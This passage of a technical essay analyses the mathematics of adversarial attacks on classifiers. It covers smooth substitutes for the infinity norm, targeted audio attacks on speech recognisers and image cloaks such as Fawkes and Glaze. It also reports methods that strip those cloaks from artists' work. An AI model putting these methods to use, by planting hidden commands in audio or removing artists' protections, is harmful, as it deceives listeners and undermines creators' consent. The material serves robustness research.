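‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The p-norm of a perturbation with n coordinates is at least its infinity norm and at most n^(1/p) times that norm. It reaches the upper limit when all the coordinates have the same absolute value. For a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072), the factor n^(1/p) is 2.23 at p = 10 and 1.08 at p = 100. For an image with 268,203 values, it is 3.49 at p = 10 and 1.13 at p = 100.

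The same factor bounds the error of an attack that minimises the p-norm exactly. If the true minimum in the infinity norm is r, the attack's perturbation has an infinity norm of at most n^(1/p) · r, and usually much closer to r. In the linear example with w = (3, 1) and a lead of 2, the smallest perturbation in the 10-norm is (0.515, 0.456), whose largest entry is 3% above the minimum of 0.5. With 3,072 weights drawn from a normal distribution, the excess is about 15% at p = 10 and 1% at p = 100.

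The problem is getting there. The derivative with respect to δ_i is

sign(δ_i) · (|δ_i| / ‖δ‖ₚ)^(p−1)

At p = 10, a coordinate half as large as the maximum gets a gradient 1/512 as strong. At p = 100 the ratio is about 10⁻³⁰, so the coordinate gets practically no gradient, just as with the infinity norm.

High powers also cause rounding errors. A change of 0.03 raised to the power 100 is about 10⁻¹⁵², which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. To avoid this, a program has to divide by the largest coordinate before taking powers and multiply by it afterwards.

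Duhme and colleagues varied p systematically in attacks, but only between 1 and 2. They ran fixed-budget attacks on nine network architectures and four datasets, setting each budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. They scored the perturbations for sparsity (how far the change is concentrated in a few pixels) and smoothness (how little a blur would alter it). Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between the two. The results don't show whether p = 10 or p = 100 would work as a substitute for the infinity norm.

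They used one attack at p = 1 and another from p = 1.01 upwards, and switching attacks noticeably changed both scores. A fair comparison of substitutes would therefore have to use the same optimiser for each.

### LogSumExp

LogSumExp replaces the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. To cover both signs, the sum needs two terms per coordinate:

L(δ) = μ · log Σ (exp(δ_i/μ) + exp(−δ_i/μ))

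The temperature μ controls the closeness of the approximation. L is always above the infinity norm, by at most μ · log(2n). The gap is largest at δ = 0, where all 2n terms are equal. For an error of at most 0.001, about a quarter of one step of an 8-bit image, μ has to be

0.001 / log(6,144) = 0.001 / 8.72 ≈ 0.000115

for CIFAR-10, and 0.000076 for 268,203 values. This error is a fixed amount, whereas the p-norm's error grows with the perturbation.

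The gradient comes from a softmax over the 2n numbers δ_i and −δ_i. Each coordinate's gradient is the softmax weight of δ_i minus the weight of −δ_i. Among coordinates much larger than μ in absolute value, one that is smaller than the largest by g gets a gradient exp(−g/μ) times that of the largest. With μ = 0.000115, this factor is 1/6,144 for a gap of 0.001 and about 10⁻¹⁵ for a gap of one image step.

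LogSumExp solves one problem with the exact norm. In the linear example, the subgradient that balances f at the solution is (0.75, 0.25), which PyTorch's tie rules never return. LogSumExp has exactly this gradient when the first coordinate exceeds the second by μ · log 3, or 0.000126. Gradient descent can therefore stop at the LogSumExp minimum, where the largest entry is only 0.00003 above 0.5.

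But the region in which both coordinates get a substantial gradient is only a few multiples of μ wide. From (0.50, 0.49), with the step size of 0.02 used earlier, the two coordinates swap places as they did under the exact norm. The search settles at the minimum only if the step size is below about 0.0006. A larger μ makes the region wider. At μ = 0.01, a coordinate 0.01 below the largest still gets 37% as much gradient as the largest, but the error can be as large as 0.087, nearly three times 8/255. Starting with a large μ and lowering it during the search is a natural compromise, but it adds another schedule to tune, much like the one for τ.

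Programs also can't evaluate the formula as written. With a change of 0.06 and μ = 0.000115, the exponential is about e⁵²², while 32-bit floating-point numbers overflow near e⁸⁸. The standard fix is to subtract the largest exponent from all of them before exponentiating, then add it back after taking the logarithm.

### A group-sparse attack that uses the softmax gradient

In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) used a version of LogSumExp in an attack called ATOS. They mainly wanted to change few pixels, or pixels that lie together in a few patches. They minimised the sum of the target's cross-entropy, a sparsity penalty and a weighted LogSumExp of the absolute changes. The LogSumExp term keeps the individual changes small.

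They set the temperature μ to 0.0001 (in their notation, p = 10⁴). A coordinate one image step below the largest then gets about 10⁻¹⁷ times the gradient of the largest coordinate, so the gradient is nearly the same as the exact norm's. They acknowledge that a closer approximation slows convergence and that the temperature could change gradually, but they chose instead to run enough iterations, 200 in each of 5 or 10 rounds.

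Their formula subtracts the largest absolute value inside the exponentials and never adds it back, so the function's value is the error of the approximation, not an estimate of the norm. The gradient they print is correct only because it treats the subtracted maximum as a constant. If a program used automatic differentiation on that maximum too, it would subtract the norm's gradient and lose most of the penalty.

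The table shows their untargeted results on CIFAR-10 for the version that limits the number of changed pixels. Both comparison attacks cap the size of each change at a preset threshold.

| Attack | Success | Pixels changed | Infinity norm (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD variant with a cap | 95.3% | 113 | 0.032 ± 0.005 |
| GSA-SCAD | 100% | 76 | 0.031 ± 0.000 |
| ATOS | 100% | 48 | 0.032 ± 0.016 |

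Heshmati and colleagues attribute the wider spread to using a penalty instead of a threshold. Some spread is a good sign in a minimum-norm search, because different images need perturbations of different sizes. A standard deviation near zero usually means that every perturbation reached the cap.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to LogSumExp. The paper presents the attack as having no preset thresholds, but the attack also clips every change at twice a preset scale, or 0.06 in this experiment. The paper doesn't report results for clipping alone. The attack also changes at most 144 values (48 pixels with three colours each) instead of all 3,072, which makes the problem of lowering the maximum one coordinate at a time about 20 times smaller.

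### Can another smoothing do much better?

Smoothing the maximum involves a tradeoff between staying close to it and keeping the gradient from changing too fast. In *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing*, Samakhoana and Grimmer (2025) asked how close a convex function can get to the largest of d numbers under a fixed limit on how fast its gradient changes. For μ = 1, the absolute changes in the gradient's entries must add up to no more than the largest absolute change in any input.

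LogSumExp meets this limit and overestimates the maximum by at most log d. Any other convex overestimate that meets it provably has a worst-case error of at least about 0.8145 · log d when d is large. For d = 10,000, this lower bound is 7.49, while LogSumExp's worst-case error is 9.21, so another such function could reduce the error by at most about 20%.

The proof compares points where different numbers of coordinates tie for a large maximum and the rest are zero. If j coordinates tie, the gradient must, by symmetry, be close to 1/j on each of them. Increasing the number of tied coordinates from j to i therefore changes the gradient's entries by a total of 2(1 − j/i). If the function is convex and its gradient changes at a limited rate, the gap between the function and the maximum must then grow by at least 2(1 − j/i)². These increases add up over a chain of moves from one coordinate at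 the maximum to d. The best chain multiplies the number of coordinates at the maximum by about 3.5 at each move, so the number of moves, and with it the error, grows in proportion to log d.

Samakhoana and Grimmer construct a slightly better smoothing than LogSumExp for every d above 2, but for 3,072 coordinates it lowers the error bound by only about 0.0003 out of 8.03. For two or three coordinates, they find the exact optimum.

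The lower bound carries over to the infinity norm, since adding the same large constant to every coordinate turns the infinity norm into an ordinary maximum plus that constant. It is much less informative about attacks. Smoothing is attractive because it reduces the number of steps needed for an error of ε from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε, but this speed-up assumes that the whole objective is convex, and a network's f isn't. The theorem also doesn't show how LogSumExp compares with the hinge, which isn't smooth and isn't meant to approximate the norm closely. With τ = 0.45 and all 3,072 values at 0.5, the hinge penalty is 153.6, while the norm is 0.5. The penalty is so much larger because it adds a term for every value above τ, and those terms give all 3,072 values a strong gradient.

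### The squared hinge

The result also depends on how one measures the rate of change. Plain gradient descent moves in ordinary straight-line distance, and by that measure LogSumExp is far from optimal. In *The Optimal Smoothings of Sublinear Functions and Convex Cones* (2025), Samakhoana and Grimmer show that for any norm, an optimal smoothing from below is the Moreau envelope, which for the infinity norm is

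the smallest value, over all u, of ‖u‖∞ + (β/2) · ‖δ − u‖₂²

The u that attains this value is the result of a proximal step. Working out the minimum gives

t + (β/2) · Σ max(|δ_i| − t, 0)²

The function is thus the sum of a threshold t and a squared hinge penalty on the absolute values above t, with t chosen so that the excesses add up to 1/β. If the absolute values add up to less than 1/β, then t = 0. The error is at most 1/(2β) regardless of the number of coordinates n, whereas the error of LogSumExp grows with log n.

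For δ = (0.02, −0.06, 0.03) and 1/β = 0.04, the threshold is t = 0.025 and the excesses are 0, 0.035 and 0.005. The gradient is β times each excess, with the sign of the coordinate, or (0, −0.875, 0.125). For the same guaranteed error, the envelope also gives more of the gradient to coordinates just below the maximum than LogSumExp does. Suppose two coordinates are 0.060 and 0.059, the rest are small, and the error must be at most 0.001. The envelope gives the second coordinate a quarter of the total gradient, while LogSumExp for a CIFAR-10 image gives it about 1/6,000.

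An attacker can also keep Carlini and Wagner's falling threshold and simply square the hinge:

½ · Σ max(|δ_i| − τ, 0)²

The gradient is now the excess itself. It falls continuously to zero as a coordinate approaches τ, so the coordinate doesn't oscillate around τ as it can under the plain hinge. But the shrinking gradient also slows progress. With a step size of 0.01, an excess of 0.05 shrinks by 1% per step and takes 459 steps to fall below 0.0005, while the plain hinge removes it in 5. Under the squared version, the coordinate never quite reaches τ, so a program that requires every |δ_i| to be below τ would reject the result.

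If the gradient of f is still nonzero, the excess stops shrinking once it equals c times the slope of f in that coordinate. As the theory of exact penalties predicts, reducing it further requires a smaller c, which weakens the push towards misclassification.

The squared hinge has an advantage when no solution fits within τ. The plain hinge tends to put the whole excess on one coordinate, but the squared hinge penalizes one large excess more than several small ones with the same total. In the linear example with τ = 0.4 and a large enough c, the plain hinge ends at (0.53, 0.4) and the squared hinge at (0.52, 0.44), whose largest coordinate is closer to the true minimum of 0.5.

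The difference can be large when there are many coordinates. On the previous section's linear CIFAR-10 classifier, the plain hinge raised one value by 0.95. The squared hinge spreads the excess in proportion to the weights, so no value exceeds τ by more than 0.008. An attacker could therefore try using the plain hinge while runs succeed and the squared hinge for the last run, which fails.

### A barrier that works from the inside

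Finlay, Pooladian and Oberman (2019), in *The LogBarrier adversarial attack*, changed both terms of the objective. They start from an image that the network already misclassifies and move towards the original without crossing back over the class boundary. Let g be the amount by which the highest wrong class's output exceeds the correct class's output. They minimise

size(δ) − λ · log g

As g approaches zero, −log g grows without limit and acts as a barrier. Lowering λ makes the barrier steeper and lets the search get closer to g = 0. In the linear example, if size is measured by the exact infinity norm, the minimum is at (0.5 + λ, 0.5 + λ). The perturbation has size 0.6 when λ = 0.1 and 0.501 when λ = 0.001.

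To find a starting point, the attack adds a small amount to about 1% of the input values, chosen at random, and repeats this with growing amounts until the network misclassifies the image. It then follows the gradient of the objective. If a step restores the correct answer, the attack repeatedly halves the distance to the previous point until the image is misclassified again. By default, λ starts at 0.1 and shrinks by a quarter after each round. With 25 rounds of up to 1,000 steps, one image can take 25,000 steps.

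The barrier replaces the misclassification term, so the attack still needs a substitute for the infinity norm. Finlay and colleagues avoided the exact norm because its subgradients are sparse, and used an average that gives large coordinates exponentially more weight:

A(δ) = Σ |δ_i| exp(α|δ_i|) / Σ exp(α|δ_i|)

As α grows, A approaches the infinity norm from below. However, raising a coordinate that is well below the average increases that coordinate's weight, which lowers the average. For absolute values of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.03 and α = 100, the derivatives are −0.05, 1.13 and −0.08, so gradient descent on A shrinks the largest coordinate and makes the two smaller ones grow. This doesn't increase the infinity norm, since neither is close to the maximum, but it lacks the simultaneous shrinking that the hinge provides. The listed default settings don't include a value for α.

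In the infinity norm, they compared the attack only with iterative gradient sign. These are the mean distances on networks with ordinary training:

| Network | LogBarrier | Iterative gradient sign |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.157 | 0.249 |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN | 0.0062 | 0.0114 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt34 | 0.0051 | 0.0270 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.0127 | 0.0024 |

The ImageNet distance is about five times longer than the rival attack's. Finlay and colleagues call the difference slight, referring to the share of images misclassified at 8/255, which was 95.2% against 99.6%. On ImageNet, their attack had to push the correct class out of the network's top five, and they don't say whether the rival attack had to do the same.

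The competing attack was probably also weak on CIFAR-10. It fooled ResNeXt34 on only 75.8% of images at a perturbation limit of 8/255, while AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-18 described earlier to zero at the same limit.

On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the barrier attack fooled 48.1% of images at 8/255, while iterative gradient sign fooled 54.9%. The barrier attack did better on the hardest images, needing a distance of 0.096 to fool 90% of the images, compared with 0.138 for iterative gradient sign. It is therefore useful for finding some adversarial example for every image, but less reliable for measuring robustness at the usual limit of 8/255.

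They also report that the attack easily overcomes a defence that saturates the softmax, but on CIFAR-10 this defence cut the attack's success rate at 8/255 from 98.7% to 54.4%. The defence doesn't change any of the network's predictions, so a good attack should succeed equally often with or without it. The drop suggests that g used probabilities instead of logits.

### How strong a push each coordinate gets

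Suppose the largest change to any value is 0.04 and τ has just dropped to 0.036. The middle columns of the table give the gradient on smaller coordinates, relative to the gradient on the largest one. The last column gives the actual gradient on each coordinate if all 3,072 are tied at 0.04.

| Penalty | At 99% of the largest | At 95% | At 50% | Each of 3,072 tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity norm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 (even split) |
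| p-norm, p = 10 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.002 | 0.0007 |
| p-norm, p = 100 | 0.37 | 0.006 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.0004 |
| LogSumExp, μ = 0.000115 | 0.03 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | below 10⁻⁷⁵ | 0.0003 |
| Squared hinge | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The p-norm with p = 10 spreads its gradient almost as widely as the squared hinge, but it is the least accurate of the three smooth substitutes in the table. The other two concentrate their gradients on coordinates within about 1% of the largest. All three divide a nearly fixed total gradient among the coordinates, between 1 and 2.23 in this case, so each coordinate's share shrinks as more coordinates tie for the largest. The hinge's total gradient grows with the number of coordinates above τ.

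A larger step size can make up for a gradient that is equally weak everywhere, but not for one that misses most of the large coordinates. Adam can help with both problems while f is zero, because it scales a weak but steady gradient up towards a full step. But the much larger gradients of f keep its running measure of gradient size high for thousands of steps. Adam also adds about 10⁻⁸ to its divisor, so it can't scale up the smallest entries in the LogSumExp row enough. With p = 10, it can also shrink coordinates at half the maximum as fast as the largest ones, which weakens the attack without lowering the norm.

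These comparisons are calculations that still lack experimental tests. Carlini and Wagner compared their hinge only with the exact norm. Finlay and colleagues included the Carlini–Wagner attack in their 2-norm tests but not in their infinity-norm tests. Heshmati and colleagues compared ATOS only with other sparse attacks, and Duhme and colleagues stopped at p = 2. None of them compared the hinge with the p-norm, LogSumExp or the squared hinge using the same misclassification term, optimiser and number of queries.

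## Falling thresholds and hinge penalties for sound and for perceived difference

The infinity norm can also measure changes to sound. A digital recording is a list of numbers, 16,000 per second in the systems below, and an attacker can change each one slightly so that a speech recogniser outputs a sentence nobody said. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, did this to DeepSpeech, a neural network that turns speech into text, and had the same problem with the norm as they had with images.

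### A falling limit on loudness

They measured size in decibels, a logarithmic scale of loudness:

dB(x) = the maximum over i of 20 · log₁₀(x_i)

dB_x(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x)

As with their hinge formula, an absolute value is missing, since samples can be negative. With it restored, the second line becomes

dB_x(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(‖δ‖∞ / ‖x‖∞)

The distortion, in decibels, is the infinity norm of the perturbation relative to the loudest sample of the recording. If the largest change is a hundredth of the loudest sample, the distortion is −40 dB. The logarithm rescales the norm's gradient, but the gradient still has only one nonzero entry, and a five-second clip has 80,000 values, 26 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image.

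Carlini and Wagner write that a search with this measure often oscillates around a solution without converging. This time they didn't use a hinge. They made the loudness a constraint and minimised the squared 2-norm:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t)

subject to: dB_x(δ) ≤ τ

Here t is the target sentence and ℓ is a loss that falls as the network's transcription approaches t. The attack starts with a large limit τ on the perturbation, lowers it whenever the search finds a solution, and stops when the search can't find one. As in a fixed-budget attack, a program can enforce this limit by clipping.

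Unlike the pixel-value hinge, this objective still favours perturbations with a smaller 2-norm below τ, so the value of c matters again. In the linear example with w = (3, 1) and a lead of 2, c = 0.4 was enough for the plain 2-norm attack. If τ limits each coordinate to 0.5, the same c gives (0.5, 0.2), which leaves a lead of 0.3. The search reaches (0.5, 0.5) only if c is at least 1, whereas any positive c would be enough with the hinge. A program that lowers τ may therefore have to raise c too.

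The attack succeeded every time in tests on 100 recordings with ten wrong target sentences each. The mean distortion was −31 dB, meaning the largest change was about 2.8% of the loudest sample. The 95% interval ran from −15 dB (18%) to −45 dB (0.6%).

This test used the network's training loss, which keeps falling as the network grows more confident in characters that are already right. Carlini and Wagner then switched to a version of the logit difference that stops at zero for each character, and they weighted each character separately because some are harder to produce than others. (The printed formula has its two terms swapped.) This lowered the mean distortion to −38 dB, less than half the earlier amplitude. But the quieter examples work reliably only if the recogniser picks the most likely character at each instant, and they often fail if it compares whole candidate sentences.

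The smallest perturbations also stopped producing the target sentence when random noise was added, even noise too weak to disturb the transcription of an ordinary recording. Withstanding such noise required perturbations about 10 dB louder, or about three times the amplitude, and withstanding MP3 compression required perturbations about 15 dB louder.

### A hinge on the threshold of hearing

A quiet change can still be audible, for example as a hiss during a pause. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) used measured hearing thresholds, as MP3 encoders do, to put the perturbation where people are least likely to hear it. Qin, Carlini and colleagues built such a threshold into a hinge penalty in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019).

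Their method relies on masking: a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. They cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples and split each window into 1,025 frequency bands. From the original recording they compute the loudness θ(k) below which a listener would not notice an added sound in band k. If p(k) is the loudness of the perturbation in that band, the penalty for one window is

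the average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

This penalty has the same shape as the pixel-value hinge, but each band in each window has its own threshold. These thresholds never fall, because human hearing and the recording determine them.

Qin and colleagues found the penalty hard to minimise from scratch, because it is hard to bring a large perturbation below the threshold and still fool the network. The decibel scale may add to the difficulty, since halving a component's amplitude always subtracts 6 dB, so the gradient with respect to amplitude is weaker for louder components.

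They therefore ran the search in two stages. The first ignores masking and looks for a perturbation with a small infinity norm, using sign steps, clipping and a limit that shrinks as in the 2018 attack. The second starts from that result, drops the limit and minimises

loss for the target sentence + α · hinge penalty

The weight α starts at a small value such as 0.05. Every 20 steps the program raises α if the attack succeeds, and every 50 steps it lowers α if the attack fails. So the second stage keeps searching for a less audible perturbation that still succeeds, although the penalty is already zero for a perturbation that lies entirely below the threshold.

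The attack produced the exact target sentence for all 1,000 recordings tested on the Lingvo recogniser. Eighty people were recruited online for three listening tests with headphones, and three participants were dropped for failing the control questions.

| Test | Clean recording | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Qin and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
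| Picked the clean clip as more natural than this one | 50% (chance) | 82% | 66% |
| Judged this clip identical to the clean one | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The first test is closest to a real attack because a victim has no original to compare with. The difference between 23% and 19% in that test was not statistically significant. When people compared the clips side by side, they could still tell them apart more often than chance, so "imperceptible" is a little too strong a word.

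Both attacks failed on every clip once a simulated room added echoes. Qin and colleagues raised success above 60% by including random simulated rooms in the search and allowing a larger perturbation. Adding the masking penalty to that version lowered its success to about 50%, and listeners still heard noise in 83% of the clips, compared with 6% of clean ones. Later attacks improved either success with echoes or audibility. *Imperio* (2019) describes examples that work when a loudspeaker plays them in real rooms, even if the microphone picks up only reflections. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) includes the hearing model and the room echoes in the first search instead of adding them afterwards.

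### Cloaking faces and artworks

Image cloaking uses a hinge penalty to protect pictures from models that would learn from them. The owner alters each picture slightly before posting it. If someone later trains a model on the pictures, the model learns the wrong features for the owner's face or artistic style.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, designed a cloak for faces. Let Φ be a feature extractor, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers describing its content. Their program takes a photo x and a photo x_T of someone else, and solves

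minimise distance(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)) + λ · max(size(δ) − ρ, 0)

They measure size with DSSIM, a score of structural dissimilarity based on SSIM, and set the budget ρ to 0.007.

Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, adapted the idea to art. They found that face cloaks did little against image generators. A face recogniser's features mostly describe identity, but a generator's features also describe objects, positions and colours, and the cloak wastes its budget on changing all of them. Glaze first makes a copy Ω(x, T) of the artwork with the same content in another style T, such as Van Gogh's, and moves the features towards that copy:

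minimise ‖Φ(Ω(x, T)) − Φ(x + δ)‖₂² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

LPIPS is the learned measure of visual difference mentioned earlier, and p is 0.05. (The paper prints a comma where the minus sign should be.)

In both formulas, the hinge applies to one number for the whole image. Pixel values need a separate hinge for each coordinate because the gradient of the maximum is sparse. But DSSIM and LPIPS depend on pixels all over the image, so the gradient of a single hinge can change many pixels at once.

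Their budgets are also fixed, which makes these programs closer to fixed-budget attacks than to minimum-norm ones. Suppose an image has a single value, changing it by δ gives a feature distance of (1 − δ)², and the budget is 0.4. For any weight of 1.2 or more, the loss is lowest at δ = 0.4. With a weight of 0.5, it is lowest at δ = 0.75, which is over budget. No weight gives a result below 0.4, because up to that point a larger change brings the features closer to the target without any penalty. Similarly, the penalty in Fawkes is zero at any size up to ρ, so a huge λ only enforces the budget, although the Fawkes paper states that the cloaked image becomes visually identical to the original as λ goes to infinity.

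Lowering the budget after each success, as Carlini and Wagner do with τ, would be difficult here. Their program can check after every run whether the network gives the wrong answer, but a cloak succeeds only if a model that someone else trains later fails to learn the face or style. To test one budget for Glaze, the artist would have to train a copycat model, which took Shan and colleagues about 18 minutes on a consumer graphics card, and then judge its pictures.

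Both tools did well in their developers' tests. Artists rated Glaze's protection successful more than 93% of the time against a model based on Stable Diffusion, compared with under 5% for unprotected art. Fawkes gave complete protection when the tracker used the same feature extractor as the cloak. On three commercial face services with unknown models, ordinary cloaks protected 100% of test photos at Microsoft, 34% at Amazon and none at Face++. Cloaks computed with an adversarially trained extractor protected 100% at all three, though the test covered only one person's face.

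A perceptual budget can also fail to measure what people see. *Oriole* (2021) applied Fawkes with the same budget of 0.007 to 54 photos of more than three million pixels each, and the changes were easy to see.

### Removing the cloak

A limit on DSSIM or LPIPS controls how visible a cloak is, but it doesn't make the cloak hard to remove. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They added random noise to protected art and then ran it through an ordinary AI upscaler, which replaced the noise and much of the cloak with plausible detail. Models trained on the cleaned images could copy the style again. The researchers could set an infinity-norm limit of 8/255 for Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but Glaze has no such limit, and they note that even its LPIPS budget is only a soft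 bound. When Glaze 2.0 came out, they found its changes more visible and its protection against upscaling no better.

In a reply on the Glaze website, the developers agree that the method had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. They argue that upscaling destroys detail in the original art, especially in faces and textured work, and they released version 2.1 in response. They later ran Hönig and colleagues' own code and added that it gives better images than the version they had written themselves, which weakens the argument about lost detail. They had made a similar point about an earlier removal method, IMPRESS, reporting in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) that it has little effect for artists who aren't famous enough to be in the model's original training data.

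Anyone can run the protection tools, so an attacker can cloak thousands of clean images, train a network on the pairs to reproduce only the perturbation, and subtract the network's output from any protected image. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *LightShed*, which flagged 99.98% of the images protected by NightShade, a related tool that aims to corrupt a model's training, and flagged no clean ones. They report that it also works on Glaze. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this success to the regular structure of existing cloaks, which an autoencoder can learn.

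By 2026 an attacker no longer needed a special tool and could use general image models instead. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave such models protected images with prompts such as "Denoise this image". They tested six protection schemes, including Mist but not Glaze or Fawkes. In one test they trained a model on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected by Mist. An automatic classifier had Van Gogh among its top three predictions for 1.3% of the model's pictures. After denoising, that rose to 74.6%, though Van Gogh was the top prediction for only 4.1%. Van Gogh is also the kind of famous artist for whom Glaze's developers say protection works least well.

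The same experiments are evidence against LightShed as a general method. In a study with 15 participants, LightShed failed to remove Mist effectively. People preferred images from models trained on unprotected pictures in more than 85% of comparisons. For two of the schemes, Pleimling and colleagues also tried to compute perturbations that would survive their denoiser, but failed both times.

Glaze's developers accept that their tool is "not a permanent solution". They compare it to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them, and expect artists to re-protect their work as new versions appear. LightShed's developers describe their attack as a way to help build stronger defences. The comparison with antivirus software fails for pictures that are already online, because an update can protect the copies an artist posts later but not those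 that other people have already downloaded.

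## Methods that keep the exact infinity norm

The penalties described so far replace the infinity norm because its gradient is sparse. An attacker can also keep the norm and avoid differentiating it. It is easy to clip a perturbation to a given size or to find the smallest perturbation that reaches a flat class boundary, and neither operation needs a pass through the model. The methods below combine these operations with the gradient of the misclassification term, which is nonzero in nearly every coordinate.

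### Proximal steps

PDPGD, the attack by Matyasko and Chau, splits every update into two parts. It first moves δ against the gradient of the misclassification term alone, which gives a point v. It then takes a proximal step, replacing v with the point u that minimises

a · ‖u‖∞ + ½ ‖u − v‖₂²

The step weight a sets how far u may move from v in exchange for a smaller norm.

Apart from a constant factor, this is the expression that defines the Moreau envelope, with a = 1/β, and its solution is v clipped at some level s. As s rises, the first term grows at rate a and the second shrinks at a rate equal to the total amount clipped. The minimum is where the two rates are equal:

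Σ max(|v_i| − s, 0) = a

The proximal step therefore clips the large coordinates to a common level s, chosen so that the total amount clipped equals a. For v = (0.6, 0.2) and a = 0.1, s is 0.5 and the result is (0.5, 0.2). For a = 0.5, s is 0.15, because the step clips 0.45 from the first coordinate and 0.05 from the second, and the result is (0.15, 0.15).

The left side of the last equation is Carlini and Wagner's hinge penalty with s as its threshold. The hinge attack sets its threshold τ directly, whereas the proximal step derives the threshold from the total excess, which a fixes, so PDPGD needs no schedule for τ. Finding s takes little more than sorting the coordinates by absolute value, which is negligible computation compared with a pass through a large network.

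In the linear example with w = (3, 1) and a lead of 2, the proximal step keeps the search at the solution (0.5, 0.5), whereas PyTorch's tie rules moved it away. PDPGD's misclassification term is log(1 + eᵐ), where m is the lead, and its slope is ½ at the class boundary. With a step size of 0.01, the gradient part of the update moves δ to (0.515, 0.505). If a = 0.02, the proximal step then clips 0.015 from the first coordinate and 0.005 from the second, which returns δ to exactly (0.5, 0.5).

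With clipping, each coordinate still moves less when more coordinates are tied. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image are tied at 0.50 and a is 0.01, each value falls by only 0.01/3,072, as it does with an evenly split subgradient. Lowering them all by 0.01 requires a = 30.72. A weight that large is safe in a proximal step because clipping never pushes a coordinate below the common level, whereas a subgradient step of 30.72 would change only the largest coordinate and move it far out of range.

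#### The weight on misclassification

The step weight is a = t/c, where t is the step size and c is the weight on the misclassification term, so a larger c means less clipping. Like ALMA, PDPGD changes c at every step of a single run. Matyasko and Chau describe the search as a game in which one player chooses the perturbation and the other chooses c. The second player raises c while the network still classifies the image correctly and lowers it once the network is wrong. They make these changes on a logarithmic scale, which amounts to

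c ← c · exp(η) after a failure

c ← c · exp(−η) after a success

The rate η starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.01 by the end. The printed formula for c doesn't match this description. It contains an indicator that equals 1 when the image is misclassified, so it would raise c after a successful attack. Reversing the indicator would make c rise after failures, but c would never come down.

The value of c matters more here than in the hinge attack, where any positive c gives the right solution as long as one fits within τ. In the linear example, PDPGD settles at (0.5, 0.5) only if c is 0.5. With c fixed at 1, it would settle at (0.775, 0.775), because log(1 + eᵐ) keeps falling as the error becomes more confident. The attack therefore depends on c reaching the right value in time, and at η = 0.1 a tenfold change in c takes 23 steps in the same direction. Matyasko and Chau smooth c with a moving average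 and keep the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run.

They also use a version of Adam, which complicates the proximal step because coordinates can have different step sizes. The exact solution still clips to a common level, but each coordinate's excess over that level is weighted in inverse proportion to its step size. Combining Adam with the simple formula above therefore does not give an exact proximal step.

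### Sign steps inside a fixed box

A fixed-budget attack sets the clipping level in advance, at ε. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard benchmark attack for this problem. Like iterative gradient sign, it repeats the update

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)

where g is the gradient of the network's loss and α is the step size. It also clips x + δ to the valid pixel range. Many versions start from a random point in the box.

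Like the linear solution, the sign step suits this norm because it moves every coordinate by the full α, including those with small gradients. With w = (3, 1) and α = 0.1, the sign step lowers the lead by 0.4. A step along the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry is also 0.1, lowers it by 0.33. With 3,072 weights drawn from a normal distribution, the sign step lowers the lead about three times as much as the scaled gradient step.

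Sign steps also move every coordinate by the same distance. In the linear example, five steps of 0.1 from zero reach (0.5, 0.5), whereas plain gradient descent on the misclassification term moves toward (0.6, 0.2).

PGD replaces the hinge attack's penalty with clipping and its τ with ε. It has no weight c because it optimises only the loss.

#### Where PGD gets stuck

A fixed step size can prevent PGD from reaching a nearby solution. Suppose the first coordinate is already at the edge of the box, and the network is wrong only when the second coordinate is between 0.012 and 0.014. With a step size of 0.01, the second coordinate moves from 0 to 0.01, then alternates between 0.02 and 0.01 forever.

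In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), Doldo, Everett and colleagues found that such cycles are common on the edge of the box when PGD can't fool the network. Their program stores a short code for each perturbation and stops as soon as one recurs. Without momentum or a changing step size, PGD would only retrace the same points, so stopping early doesn't alter the result. Stopping early saved up to 96% of the iterations, depending on the model. A cycle means that this run will never succeed, but the box may still contain an adversarial example, as it does here.

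The saturation described earlier also affects PGD with cross-entropy. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, used it to attack a CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255 and measured an accuracy of 90.2%. Dividing the logits by a million reduced the measured accuracy to 12.9%, and also using a larger step size reduced it to 2.5%.

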